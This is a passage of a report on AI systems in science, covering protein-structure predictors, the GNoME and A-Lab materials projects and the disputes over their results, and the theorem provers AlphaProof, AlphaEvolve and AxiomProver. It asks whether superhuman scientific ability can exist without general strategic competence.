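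Memorization also causes errors on new proteins. The human protein BCCIP has two versions that share about 80% of their sequence but have very different shapes. AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict one version accurately but incorrectly predict the same shape for the other.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, November 2026) is the most detailed study so far. Real proteins move between shapes, and physics determines how much time they spend in each. Hasyim measured how likely a co-folding model called Boltz-2 is to produce each shape, including very rare ones. Running the model repeatedly would not work, because a shape with a one-in-a-million chance takes about a million runs to appear once.

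Hasyim's method, transition path sampling, keeps the early steps of a finished run and slightly alters the random numbers in the later ones. A rule then accepts or rejects the new result, favouring shapes that have rarely come up. Because the size of this bias is known, Hasyim can correct for it and recover the model's own probabilities.

Those probabilities were often far from reality. Chignolin, a tiny protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded shape. EF-Tu, which helps bacteria build proteins, opens when it carries a molecule called GDP. Crystals show this open form, but Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0009% chance. The model also often produced the antibiotic aurodox with about five of its eleven asymmetric centres mirrored, which makes it a different molecule.

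Other results suggest that the model has learned some physics. When EF-Tu was predicted without GDP or any other partner, it sometimes came out half-open, in a shape unlike any training structure. Hasyim checked this shape with two standard models of the forces between atoms. One had an energy minimum exactly there, which suggests the shape is stable, but the other had no minimum there. Boltz-2 also placed a compound in a different pocket of the protein p38α when a second drug occupied the compound's usual pocket. This matches crystal structures, but the training data contained structures of both arrangements.

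Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned physics and memorised structures, and the other studies are consistent with that. These systems have a world model in this report's sense, but it covers only molecular shapes and has large gaps even there. A system can therefore be superhuman at a scientific prediction without a sound general model of the physics behind it. This makes narrow systems easier to build than one might fear, but less useful for drug design, where the interesting molecules are often new.

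### Spillover from folding to general reasoning

Researchers can hardly test AlphaFold for a gain in general reasoning, because they can't ask it general questions. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested for such a gain by teaching protein structure to Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose language model with about nine billion weights.

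A program used the coordinates of 1,000 proteins to generate 12 multiple-choice questions about each one, along with the answers. One question asked whether two amino acids touch, and another asked which of two pairs of amino acids is closer together. The model received the protein's sequence, sometimes with evidence from related proteins, but never the coordinates.

A second training signal came from a fixed decoder that reconstructed the protein's shape from the language model's internal state. Training adjusted that state to make the reconstruction more accurate. Liu and colleagues left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, plus a temporary module that linked the model to the decoder. Before testing, they removed everything specific to proteins except what the add-on had learned.

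They then tested the model on 76,725 questions from ten benchmarks, one of which they had built themselves. Average scores over three training runs rose on all ten:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTB-Core | 3D geometry described in text | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| SpatialViz | Spatial puzzles with pictures | 26.6 | 32.7 |
| VSI | Spatial questions about videos | 58.5 | 60.2 |
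| GraphQA Easy | Networks of nodes and links | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| GraphQA Hard | Harder questions of the same kind | 32.7 | 39.5 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| ChemBench | Chemistry | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| ChemBench4K | Chemistry | 63.6 | 67.9 |
| Lab-Bench | Laboratory and research work | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| SciBench | Scientific calculations | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| **Mean** | | **45.1** | **48.3** |

Three control runs used the same question format and the same amount of training. The mean rose by only 0.9 percentage points when the answers came from a random shape unrelated to the protein. It fell by 0.1 points when the model learned only to copy answer codes, and by 0.3 points when the answers belonged to other proteins. Correct answers about real proteins therefore contributed something beyond practice with the format.

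The result did not hold for every model. Training on the questions alone, without the decoder, raised the mean by 5.4 points for a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen, 4.8 for a four-billion version and 3.2 for the nine-billion one. InternVL3.5-8B gained 1.5 points, and Google's Gemma-4-12B showed no measurable gain.

One reason to doubt that the trained model reasons better is that the original model had strange answering habits. On one SpatialViz task, it answered D to 79 of 80 questions, and D was never correct. Training raised its score on that task from 1% to 50%, which may largely mean that it stopped answering D. Three quarters of the gain on FTB-Core came from a single task, on which the original model had answered A or B 946 times out of 1,000, although the correct answers were spread about evenly over four options. Scores on the other eight benchmarks still improved by 2.8 points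 on average, but Liu and colleagues did not audit them in the same way.

Liu and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and most of the instructions asked for only the final answer. Someone with a hard problem would normally leave that reasoning on, and the gain might then be smaller or vanish.

The model also did not become good at folding. On a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match, its structures scored 0.17, up from 0.05. In separate runs, Liu and colleagues varied the number of training proteins from 50 to 4,000. The general gain peaked at 3.7 points with 2,000 proteins. With 4,000 it was still 3.0 points, yet the model answered only 42% of new protein questions correctly, while blind guessing would get about 43%. So the improvement in general scores does not depend on being able to predict how proteins fold.

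Liu and colleagues leave open whether the model acquired reusable reasoning, made better use of abilities it already had, or adapted to the answer format. Whatever the explanation, the spillover was a few points on geometry, graphs and science questions. None of the ten benchmarks was built to test negotiation, deception or planning against an opponent, and the score fell by 1.9 points on the one video task that involved planning a route.

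The study is better evidence about adding scientific training to a general-purpose model than about building a separate predictor. Qwen could already read questions on almost any subject, so even a slight change in its reasoning could affect its answers on any of them. We would need separate evidence to know whether scientific training improves strategic skills in much stronger models.

### What people supplied

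AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of laboratory work. Its training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had filled one protein at a time. Jumper and colleagues also compiled a database of more than two billion sequences, which the system searches for relatives of the target protein. Accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 relatives. The designers also built in some of their own knowledge, such as the rule that the distances between any three points must be able to form a triangle.

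A biologist using AlphaFold still has to decide which protein structure is worth predicting and what to do with the prediction. This puts AlphaFold at level 1 on King's scale of scientific autonomy.

Structure prediction makes some laboratory work unnecessary. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (2025) cites earlier searches for new drug-like molecules in which AlphaFold 2's predicted structures led to about as many hits, of about the same quality, as experimentally measured ones. But the researchers still had to choose the target and test the candidates.

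Humans do a larger share of the work when the aim is to design a new protein. Lu and Huang (2026) point out in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* that structure predictors are often trained only on molecules that bind, so their confidence scores rate only the predicted position, not whether the molecules bind at all. Many designs that pass a common confidence threshold do not bind when tested. In an analysis of 3,766 designs with laboratory results, physics-based measures helped distinguish the designs that bind from those that don't.

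Designers also have to notice what the model leaves out. In one enzyme-design project, the reaction needed a water molecule that the design did not explicitly include. The team made the enzyme five times faster by copying a feature of natural enzymes. Lu and Huang expect automated laboratories to take over more of this cycle. The predictor would then be one part of a larger system that may well plan.

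### Which question AlphaFold answers

AlphaFold shows that superhuman scientific capability can exist without general strategic competence, provided that predicting structures counts as science. That is hard to deny, since half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for this work. But the people who built AlphaFold chose the problem, found the data and invented the method over several years. Yudkowsky, Gillen and Barnett say that this kind of research requires planning, so AlphaFold's success does not count against their claim.

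AlphaFold is much weaker evidence that narrow systems could cover a wide range of scientific problems. Structure prediction suited a narrow system unusually well because it had a fixed input and output, about 100,000 solved examples and an automatic way to score answers. Few open problems in biology have all of these, and the tests with altered pockets and switching shapes show that accuracy can drop quickly when cases differ from familiar examples.

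The evidence on competition between specialised and general-purpose systems is mixed. Liu and colleagues asked five general-purpose language models to write out protein coordinates directly, and all of them scored below the weak 0.17 of their adapted model. Specialised systems remain far ahead at this task. But a general-purpose model does not need to match them, because it can run a folding program as a tool and read the result. A system that used AlphaFold this way would have broad abilities even though AlphaFold itself remained narrow.

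## Materials discovery: GNoME and the A-Lab

AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had taken decades to measure. Chemists looking for new inorganic crystals, the basis of batteries, computer chips and solar panels, can also get examples from a physics calculation that estimates how stable a proposed crystal would be. In 2023 Google DeepMind used this calculation to train GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), which searched for stable crystals on a scale that no team of chemists could match. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make predicted crystals in a furnace. Together, the two projects cover more of the work of science than structure prediction does, but chemists disputed the results of both.

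### When a crystal counts as stable

A crystal's formation energy is its energy relative to that of the pure elements it contains, usually in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means that the elements release energy when they combine. The crystal can still be unstable, because its atoms might release even more energy by forming other compounds. *Developing an improved Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Network framework* (2019) therefore defines stability as the difference between a compound's formation energy and that of the lowest-energy mixture with the same overall composition.

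Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0 and the compound AB has an energy of −1.0 eV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB. That mixture has a total energy of 2 × 0 + 2 × (−1.0) = −2.0 eV, or −0.5 eV per atom. A₃B is stable only if its energy is at or below −0.5 eV per atom. At −0.4, it would tend to decompose into A and AB.

On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull, which a new discovery can lower. Suppose chemists know a compound A₂B with an energy of −0.70, slightly below the −0.67 of a mixture of A and AB. If someone then finds A₃B at −0.60, a mixture of A₃B and AB can reach −0.73 at the same composition as A₂B, so A₂B no longer counts as stable. GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable in this way.

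### How GNoME searches

The usual way to calculate these energies is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical treatment of the electrons in a material. DFT is too slow to run on a billion candidates, so GNoME makes a quick prediction first and saves the calculation for the most promising ones. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop with four steps:

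1. A program proposes candidates by taking known crystals and replacing some or all atoms of one element with another. A separate method starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements for each promising formula.
2. A graph neural network predicts each candidate's energy. It treats every atom as a point and links atoms that are less than 4 ångströms apart. The points exchange information along these links a few times, and the network then outputs one number. Ten separately trained networks judge each candidate.
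3. DFT calculates the energies of the candidates that look best.
4. The networks train again on the enlarged set of results, and the newly found stable crystals become starting points for more proposals.

Merchant and colleagues ran this loop six times. DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures the networks selected at first, and more than 80% by the end. When the networks had only a formula to work from, the share rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier searches. The average error in predicted energy fell from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom.

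The numbers that Merchant and colleagues reported in 2023 refer to very different things:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed | over 1 billion |
| Crystals below the old convex hull, according to DFT | 2.2 million |
| New crystals on the updated hull | 381,000 |
| Crystals that other researchers had made independently | 736 |

The middle two differ because many of the new crystals displaced one another. For comparison, other researchers raised the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023.

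GNoME is superhuman at its task, since nobody can look at a crystal and estimate its energy to within 0.011 eV per atom. Its advantage over DFT is speed, not accuracy, because it learned from DFT calculations.

The search also matches the first two steps of the argument that hard science requires strategy. Stable crystals are rare among the candidates, and predicted results steer the search towards them. But GNoME can predict only energies. It can't represent a budget or a rival laboratory, and it doesn't plan, because it doesn't compare sequences of steps. Its near misses were also informative, because DFT calculations showed how far each one was from being stable.

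Merchant and colleagues used the same calculations to train another network, which predicts the forces on moving atoms. Although its training data covered only crystals settling into low-energy positions, the network also worked on melted materials and could identify good ion conductors among 623 unfamiliar compositions. Its ability extended well beyond its training data, but only to other problems in the physics of atoms.

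### How the A-Lab makes a compound

A stable crystal may still be hard to make, and DFT gives no recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, built the A-Lab to find recipes by experiment. For each target it works as follows:

1. A model trained on 33,343 published recipes looks for known compounds similar to the target and suggests up to five sets of starting powders. Another model suggests a temperature.
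2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
3. A machine shines X-rays at the product and records how they scatter, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network compares this pattern with simulated ones and estimates which compounds are present.
4. If the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposes a different recipe.

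The algorithm assumes that solids react two at a time. It has the robots repeat a failed recipe at a lower temperature to identify the intermediate compounds that form. It then searches for starting powders that avoid intermediates which leave little energy to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the original intermediates left only 0.008 eV per atom. The algorithm found a route through another compound that left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

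This counts as planning, because the algorithm compares sequences of reactions by their predicted results. The A-Lab also has agency, since it picks experiments for their expected effect on the yield, but it can choose only powders and temperatures. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of its 17 failures, and a chemist would normally respond by regrinding the sample and heating it longer or hotter. The algorithm did not have those options, but when the researchers tried them by hand, two more targets formed.

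In 17 days, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets (63%), by the corrected count. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36, so the literature contributed more than revising failed recipes did. The researchers did not give human chemists the same targets, so the result does not show that the A-Lab is better than human chemists.

People also chose the targets, drawing them from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. They excluded compounds that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements or that would react with air, then kept those whose ingredients were easy to get. During the run, people refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults. This puts the A-Lab at level 3 on King's scale.

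### The dispute over what the A-Lab had made

The original paper claimed 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days. He told VentureBeat, in *AI meets materials science*, that some of the models fitted to the X-ray data were "completely different to the data".

Palgrave and others then went through the results compound by compound. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials at all. They found problems with 35 of the 36 products that the original paper treated as full successes, a different group from the 36 in the corrected count. Some products had more than one problem:

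- For 24, there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a known compound with a more random arrangement existed.
- For 18, the fit to the X-ray data was very poor.
- For 8, the researchers had fitted a different structure from the predicted one.
- For 3, the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals.

The most common problem concerns disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements randomly share the same set of positions. DFT calculations usually assign each element its own fixed positions, so a known disordered material can appear in a database as a new ordered one.

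For example, the predicted structure of the target Mg₃NiO₄ had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would have caused extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. Those peaks were missing, and the product looked like a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were very probably lead-antimony compounds known since the 1980s and related to the pigment Naples Yellow.

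Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published plots, and they do not call their fits definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, conceded in 2023 that a human could analyse the patterns better. But he told Nature for a 2025 feature that a reanalysis had shown that the A-Lab's identifications were reliable. He added that making a disordered version of a predicted compound normally counts as a success.

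An *Author Correction* by Szymanski and colleagues later resolved part of this. They removed one target that had mistakenly been in the training data and reclassified four successes as inconclusive. They confirmed the other 36 by hand, this time checking whether known compounds could explain the patterns instead. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science.

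This means the two sides now agree on the critics' main point about novelty. They still disagree about whether a disordered product counts as the target, which is partly a matter of definition. Even on Ceder's definition, the A-Lab was better at making the materials people had asked for than at recognising whether they were discoveries.

### Are GNoME's crystals new, real and useful?

In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" that any of the proposed compounds were at once novel, credible and useful.

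Usefulness was the easiest to check. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up about 11% of the list of stable structures. Cheetham and Seshadri also argue that a compound becomes a material only when it shows a useful function, and nobody had demonstrated one for the crystals on the list.

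They doubted that some of the other compounds could exist. One has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and its predicted structure contains whole fluorine molecules, unlike any known fluoride. To test novelty, they picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal.

Disorder was again a large part of the problem. GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. DFT describes crystals at absolute zero, where stability depends only on energy. At furnace temperatures, random mixing also makes a crystal more stable. If the two metals mix freely at 1,000 °C, they stabilize it by about 0.03 eV per atom, nearly three times GNoME's average error. A network can therefore reproduce DFT accurately and still be wrong about which crystal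 will form.

Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues trained a model on measured crystals to predict disorder. According to Nature, they used it to estimate that 80% to 84% of GNoME's roughly 380,000 stable crystals would be disordered in reality. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead developers, accepted that many probably would be. He described GNoME as a signpost to compounds that deserve further study.

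DeepMind replied to the critics that other researchers had made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. This is good evidence that many predictions are correct, particularly because GNoME started from the 2021 versions of existing databases. It is weaker evidence that GNoME is useful, because those researchers found the compounds without its help. Better evidence of usefulness is that GNoME's structures helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds, which may have uses in electronics and energy storage.

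Cheetham and Seshadri found the overall compositions credible and suggested adding basic chemical knowledge to the method, for instance that the rare-earth elements behave very similarly.

### MatterGen and the laboratories of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates crystals that should have a property the user specifies. Like AlphaFold 3, it uses diffusion, gradually refining the types of atoms, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit. In the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the MatterGen paper, the developers claim that MatterGen's crystals are about twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generative models.

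MatterGen's developers made one of these crystals, TaCr₂O₆, in a laboratory. It is an oxide of tantalum and chromium that they expected to be very hard. It came out disordered. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it was a known material. In 1971, chemists had reported an oxide with the same structure and equal amounts of the two metals. That oxide was in the reference data the developers used to check for novelty, and MatterGen's training data contained ordered versions of it.

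Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the exact composition of MatterGen's proposal before. But chemists already knew that the proportions of the two metals can vary continuously, so almost any new ratio would be a "new" compound. This ratio was also not an improvement, since the product had a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known oxide. Juelsholt also reanalysed the X-ray data and found that the sample was closer to the known composition than its makers had thought, although he recommends measuring it again.

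Other projects had clearer successes on a smaller scale. Northwestern University's Helix (2026) reports that a Singapore-led collaboration used machine learning to search one class of oxides and obtained two new crystals in 2025. At Duke University, Haozhe Wang's team had Google's AI Co-Scientist choose the conditions for growing an extremely thin semiconductor, taking into account published results and the laboratory's own equipment. Sun Tao (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist who dares to hand the lab to AI"), reports that the material grew at the first attempt, although a student had expected months of trials. Wang said the process was not a fully closed loop, because people remained very important.

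Robotic laboratories now run around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. They still need human repairs, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) indicates. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) reports that language-model agents have begun to run complex materials simulations from start to finish.

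General-purpose models can already do some of the search that GNoME was built for. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, the company's own 2026 benchmark, tested seven of them on the open-ended task of finding new electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. All seven found new candidates that passed the computational checks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of four per run. But across all the models, only one candidate had a plausible synthesis route. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may find more candidates that could plausibly be made.

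### Where a calculation could keep score

GNoME improved so quickly because DFT automatically checked its predictions. But these checks don't cover disorder, how hard a crystal is to make or whether it is useful, all of which matter to chemists. For example, among A-Lab targets that DFT placed on or near the hull, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between calculated stability and whether the synthesis worked.

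None of the corrections to these systems obviously requires general strategic competence. Margraf's model predicts disorder and is as narrow as GNoME. A program that identifies X-ray patterns could also compare a new compound with every known alternative before reporting a discovery, without knowing anything about people or institutions. The obstacle may be a lack of suitable data. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that data are too scarce, and synthesis too complex, for AI to succeed without deep chemical insight. This is a reason to doubt that narrow systems will soon cover the whole field, but chemical insight is different from strategic competence.

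Choosing the goal is harder to automate with a narrow system, because a useful material has to meet someone's needs at an acceptable cost. People can make that judgement, as they did when they removed toxic elements from the A-Lab's targets or specified a property for MatterGen. This leaves much of the planning to humans, but the A-Lab still revised its own experiments over 17 days using only information about powders, heat and X-rays.

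## Theorem provers built for mathematics: AlphaProof and its relatives

A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, which is a more complete check than the energy calculations behind GNoME. Google DeepMind used this kind of verification to train AlphaProof, which searches for proofs roughly as the company's earlier programs searched for moves in chess and Go. AlphaProof plans extensively, but its plans don't involve people or the physical world.

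### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, so referees can miss errors. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from strict logical rules. Most of the provers discussed here use one called Lean. Its users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

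At any point in a proof, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. The user changes the state with a tactic, a short command such as "split this goal in two" or "apply that theorem". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which the available fact is *a* = *b* and the goal is *b* = *a*. A single tactic, which reverses the equation, proves the goal. When no goals are left, a trusted core program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

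The kernel can check proofs automatically during reinforcement learning, so a fluent but wrong argument earns no reward. But it only accepts or rejects, so a proof that fails at the last step scores the same as nonsense. AlphaProof addresses this by training a network to estimate how many steps remain.

### How AlphaProof learns

The network has about three billion weights, which is small for a language model. Given a proof state, it suggests tactics and estimates how far the state is from a finished proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

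1. The network learns to predict text from about 300 billion word fragments of code and mathematics. It then imitates people, using some 300,000 examples from Mathlib of a proof state and the tactic that a human chose next.
2. A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translates about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translates each problem in several ways, which yields about 80 million formal statements. Many are mistranslations, but these are still useful, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any well-formed statement.
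3. AlphaProof attempts these statements and learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts. A scheduling program favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and gives more computing time to those it has failed before.
4. For an especially hard problem, Gemini and simpler programs write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and on the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

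The third stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 20 days. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days.

The fourth stage resembles what a good mathematics student does when stuck, which is to try an easier version first. It made a large difference on problems that AlphaProof had not seen in training:

| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
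|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and exclude geometry. The Putnam is an American contest for undergraduates. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

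### A search tree for a simple statement

The statement "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is enough to show how AlphaProof's search proceeds, though AlphaProof would solve it instantly. P could be "*n* is even" and Q could be "*n* is greater than 10". The probabilities and step counts below are invented.

```
If P and Q, then Q and P
├── argue by contradiction    (probability 0.6, about 5 steps)
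└── assume "P and Q"          (probability 0.4, about 3 steps)
    ├── use the assumption as it stands    (Lean rejects this)
    └── split the goal in two
        ├── prove Q: take the second half of the assumption
        └── prove P: take the first half of the assumption
```

The network at first prefers to argue by contradiction, so the search tries that tactic and looks at the proof state it leads to. The network estimates that a proof along this route would take five steps. The search then tries the other tactic, and the estimate there is three steps. To decide where to look next, it gives each tactic a score, which in slightly simplified form is

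γ^(*d* − 1) + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (*n* + 1)

Here *d* is the estimated number of steps, counting this one, and *p* is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. *N* is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this state, and *n* is the number of times it has tried this tactic. The constant γ is below 1, so shorter proofs score higher. The second term is a bonus for tactics that look promising but have rarely been tried, and *c* sets its size.

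With γ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, contradiction scores 0.66 + 0.21 = 0.87 and the assumption scores 0.81 + 0.14 = 0.95, so the search continues from the assumption. Lean rejects the attempt to use it as it stands, because "P and Q" is not literally the same statement as "Q and P". Splitting the goal works, and one more tactic finishes each half. If this route had gone badly, its estimated length would have risen, its bonus would have shrunk, and the search would have gone back to contradiction.

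When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof has to prove every part, and it works first on the part that looks hardest. It counts only the steps on the longest branch, which rewards it for dividing a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof therefore has agency and can plan. Its search for rare proofs fits the first two steps of the argument that hard science requires strategy.

### The 2024 Olympiad

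DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO, alongside AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. Each contestant has two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, which had to be found before it could be proved. Gemini guessed 500 answers for each, and AlphaProof helped rule out the wrong ones. On two of the problems, it disproved at least 98% of the guesses.

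According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal translation of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof was therefore not superhuman in 2024, since dozens of teenagers scored higher in much less time.

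AlphaGeometry 2's language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a program that applies fixed rules works out what follows. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, better than an average gold medallist.

But Olympiad geometry may need less insight than people assume. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of 30 IMO problems, and a few simple rules for choosing them raised this to 28. That supports Ngo's objection to the argument from hard tasks, because a task can be very hard for people and still need hardly any general ability.

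### Could AlphaProof plan anything else?

AlphaProof's actions are lines of Lean code, and its environment is a set of formulas. To make it plan a hostile takeover, someone would have to describe the shareholders, the regulators and their likely reactions as Lean definitions. That person would be supplying the world model, which is the hard part of the planning. The network's step estimates would also be of little use, because it learned them from mathematical proofs.

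Planning is also easier in Lean than in war or business. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. Lean computes exactly what each tactic does, and AlphaProof can freely return to any earlier state, so it doesn't have to commit to any step until it has a complete proof. A general or a chief executive acts on poor forecasts, can't take back most moves, and faces opponents who adapt.

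AlphaProof's learning method transfers to new domains much better than the trained system does. The method descends from AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go. But each new use needed fresh training and an environment with exact rules, and nobody has an exact simulator of people and institutions. I think this makes AlphaProof good evidence that skilled planning can exist without strategic awareness. The network probably learned a little about people from code comments and word problems, but it has no obvious way to use that knowledge when it can only suggest proof tactics.

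The more serious worry is that a general-purpose model did much of the work around AlphaProof. Gemini translated the training problems, guessed the Olympiad answers and wrote many of the variants. People could do these jobs in principle, and experts wrote about 2,500 translations by hand to train the translator. But an expert who translated ten problems a day would need more than 270 years to translate a million. A specialised translation model might replace Gemini, though DeepMind made its own by adapting Gemini. So DeepMind could not easily have built AlphaProof, a narrow system, without a general one.

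### AlphaEvolve: the same pattern with a general-purpose model inside

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies the pattern of proposing and checking to computer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a problem description, a simple program that solves the problem badly, and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot change. A language model then rewrites the program, the function scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting points for further rewriting.

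One suitable problem is filling a grid with as many ones as possible without placing four of them at the corners of a rectangle. A program can quickly count the ones and check for forbidden rectangles. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve on problems of this type. Unlike a proof, a grid can be nearly as good as the record, so the system can use the score to tell which changes help. Users can also evolve a program that searches for good grids instead of evolving the grid itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that the language model, which takes a lot of compute, is then needed only to design the search, which takes little compute to run.

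The same loop works on any problem where a program can score the candidate solutions. Google lists uses in correcting errors in DNA sequencing, predicting disasters and stabilising power grids, the last only in simulation. But this breadth comes from Gemini, which proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve does not train Gemini on the user's problem, and relies on the model's existing knowledge of code and science. The loop can only produce programs with high scores, but the model inside it has broader abilities, which it would keep if someone removed the loop. AlphaEvolve is therefore weak evidence that scientific and strategic abilities can be separated, even though its output is as confined as AlphaProof's.

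### How specialised provers did in 2026

By early 2026 specialised provers had moved from contests to research. AxiomProver, built by the company Axiom Math, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). It then proved an open conjecture in algebra. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports that mathematicians gave AxiomProver the conjecture in ordinary language, with a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. AxiomProver did both without further help, and the mathematicians wrote the paper afterwards.

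AxiomProver also proved the main new theorem of *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) from its statement alone. For *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), it proved a number theory identity at the core of the paper, but the mathematicians did not formalise the geometry that made the identity important. People chose the questions in all three cases. AxiomProver may well be superhuman at some of this work, but it is a less clear example of a narrow system than AlphaProof because it has to understand statements in ordinary language.

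The most informative experiment compared AlphaProof with a general-purpose model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which copies of Gemini write partial proofs in Lean and can pass the gaps to AlphaProof. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so a cheaper version of Gemini ranks the partial proofs by how promising they are. The system solved nine of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, including two from 1970, and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences.

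They then tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems:

| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof alone | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (a smaller model) with Lean | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with Lean and AlphaProof | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean | 9 of 9 |

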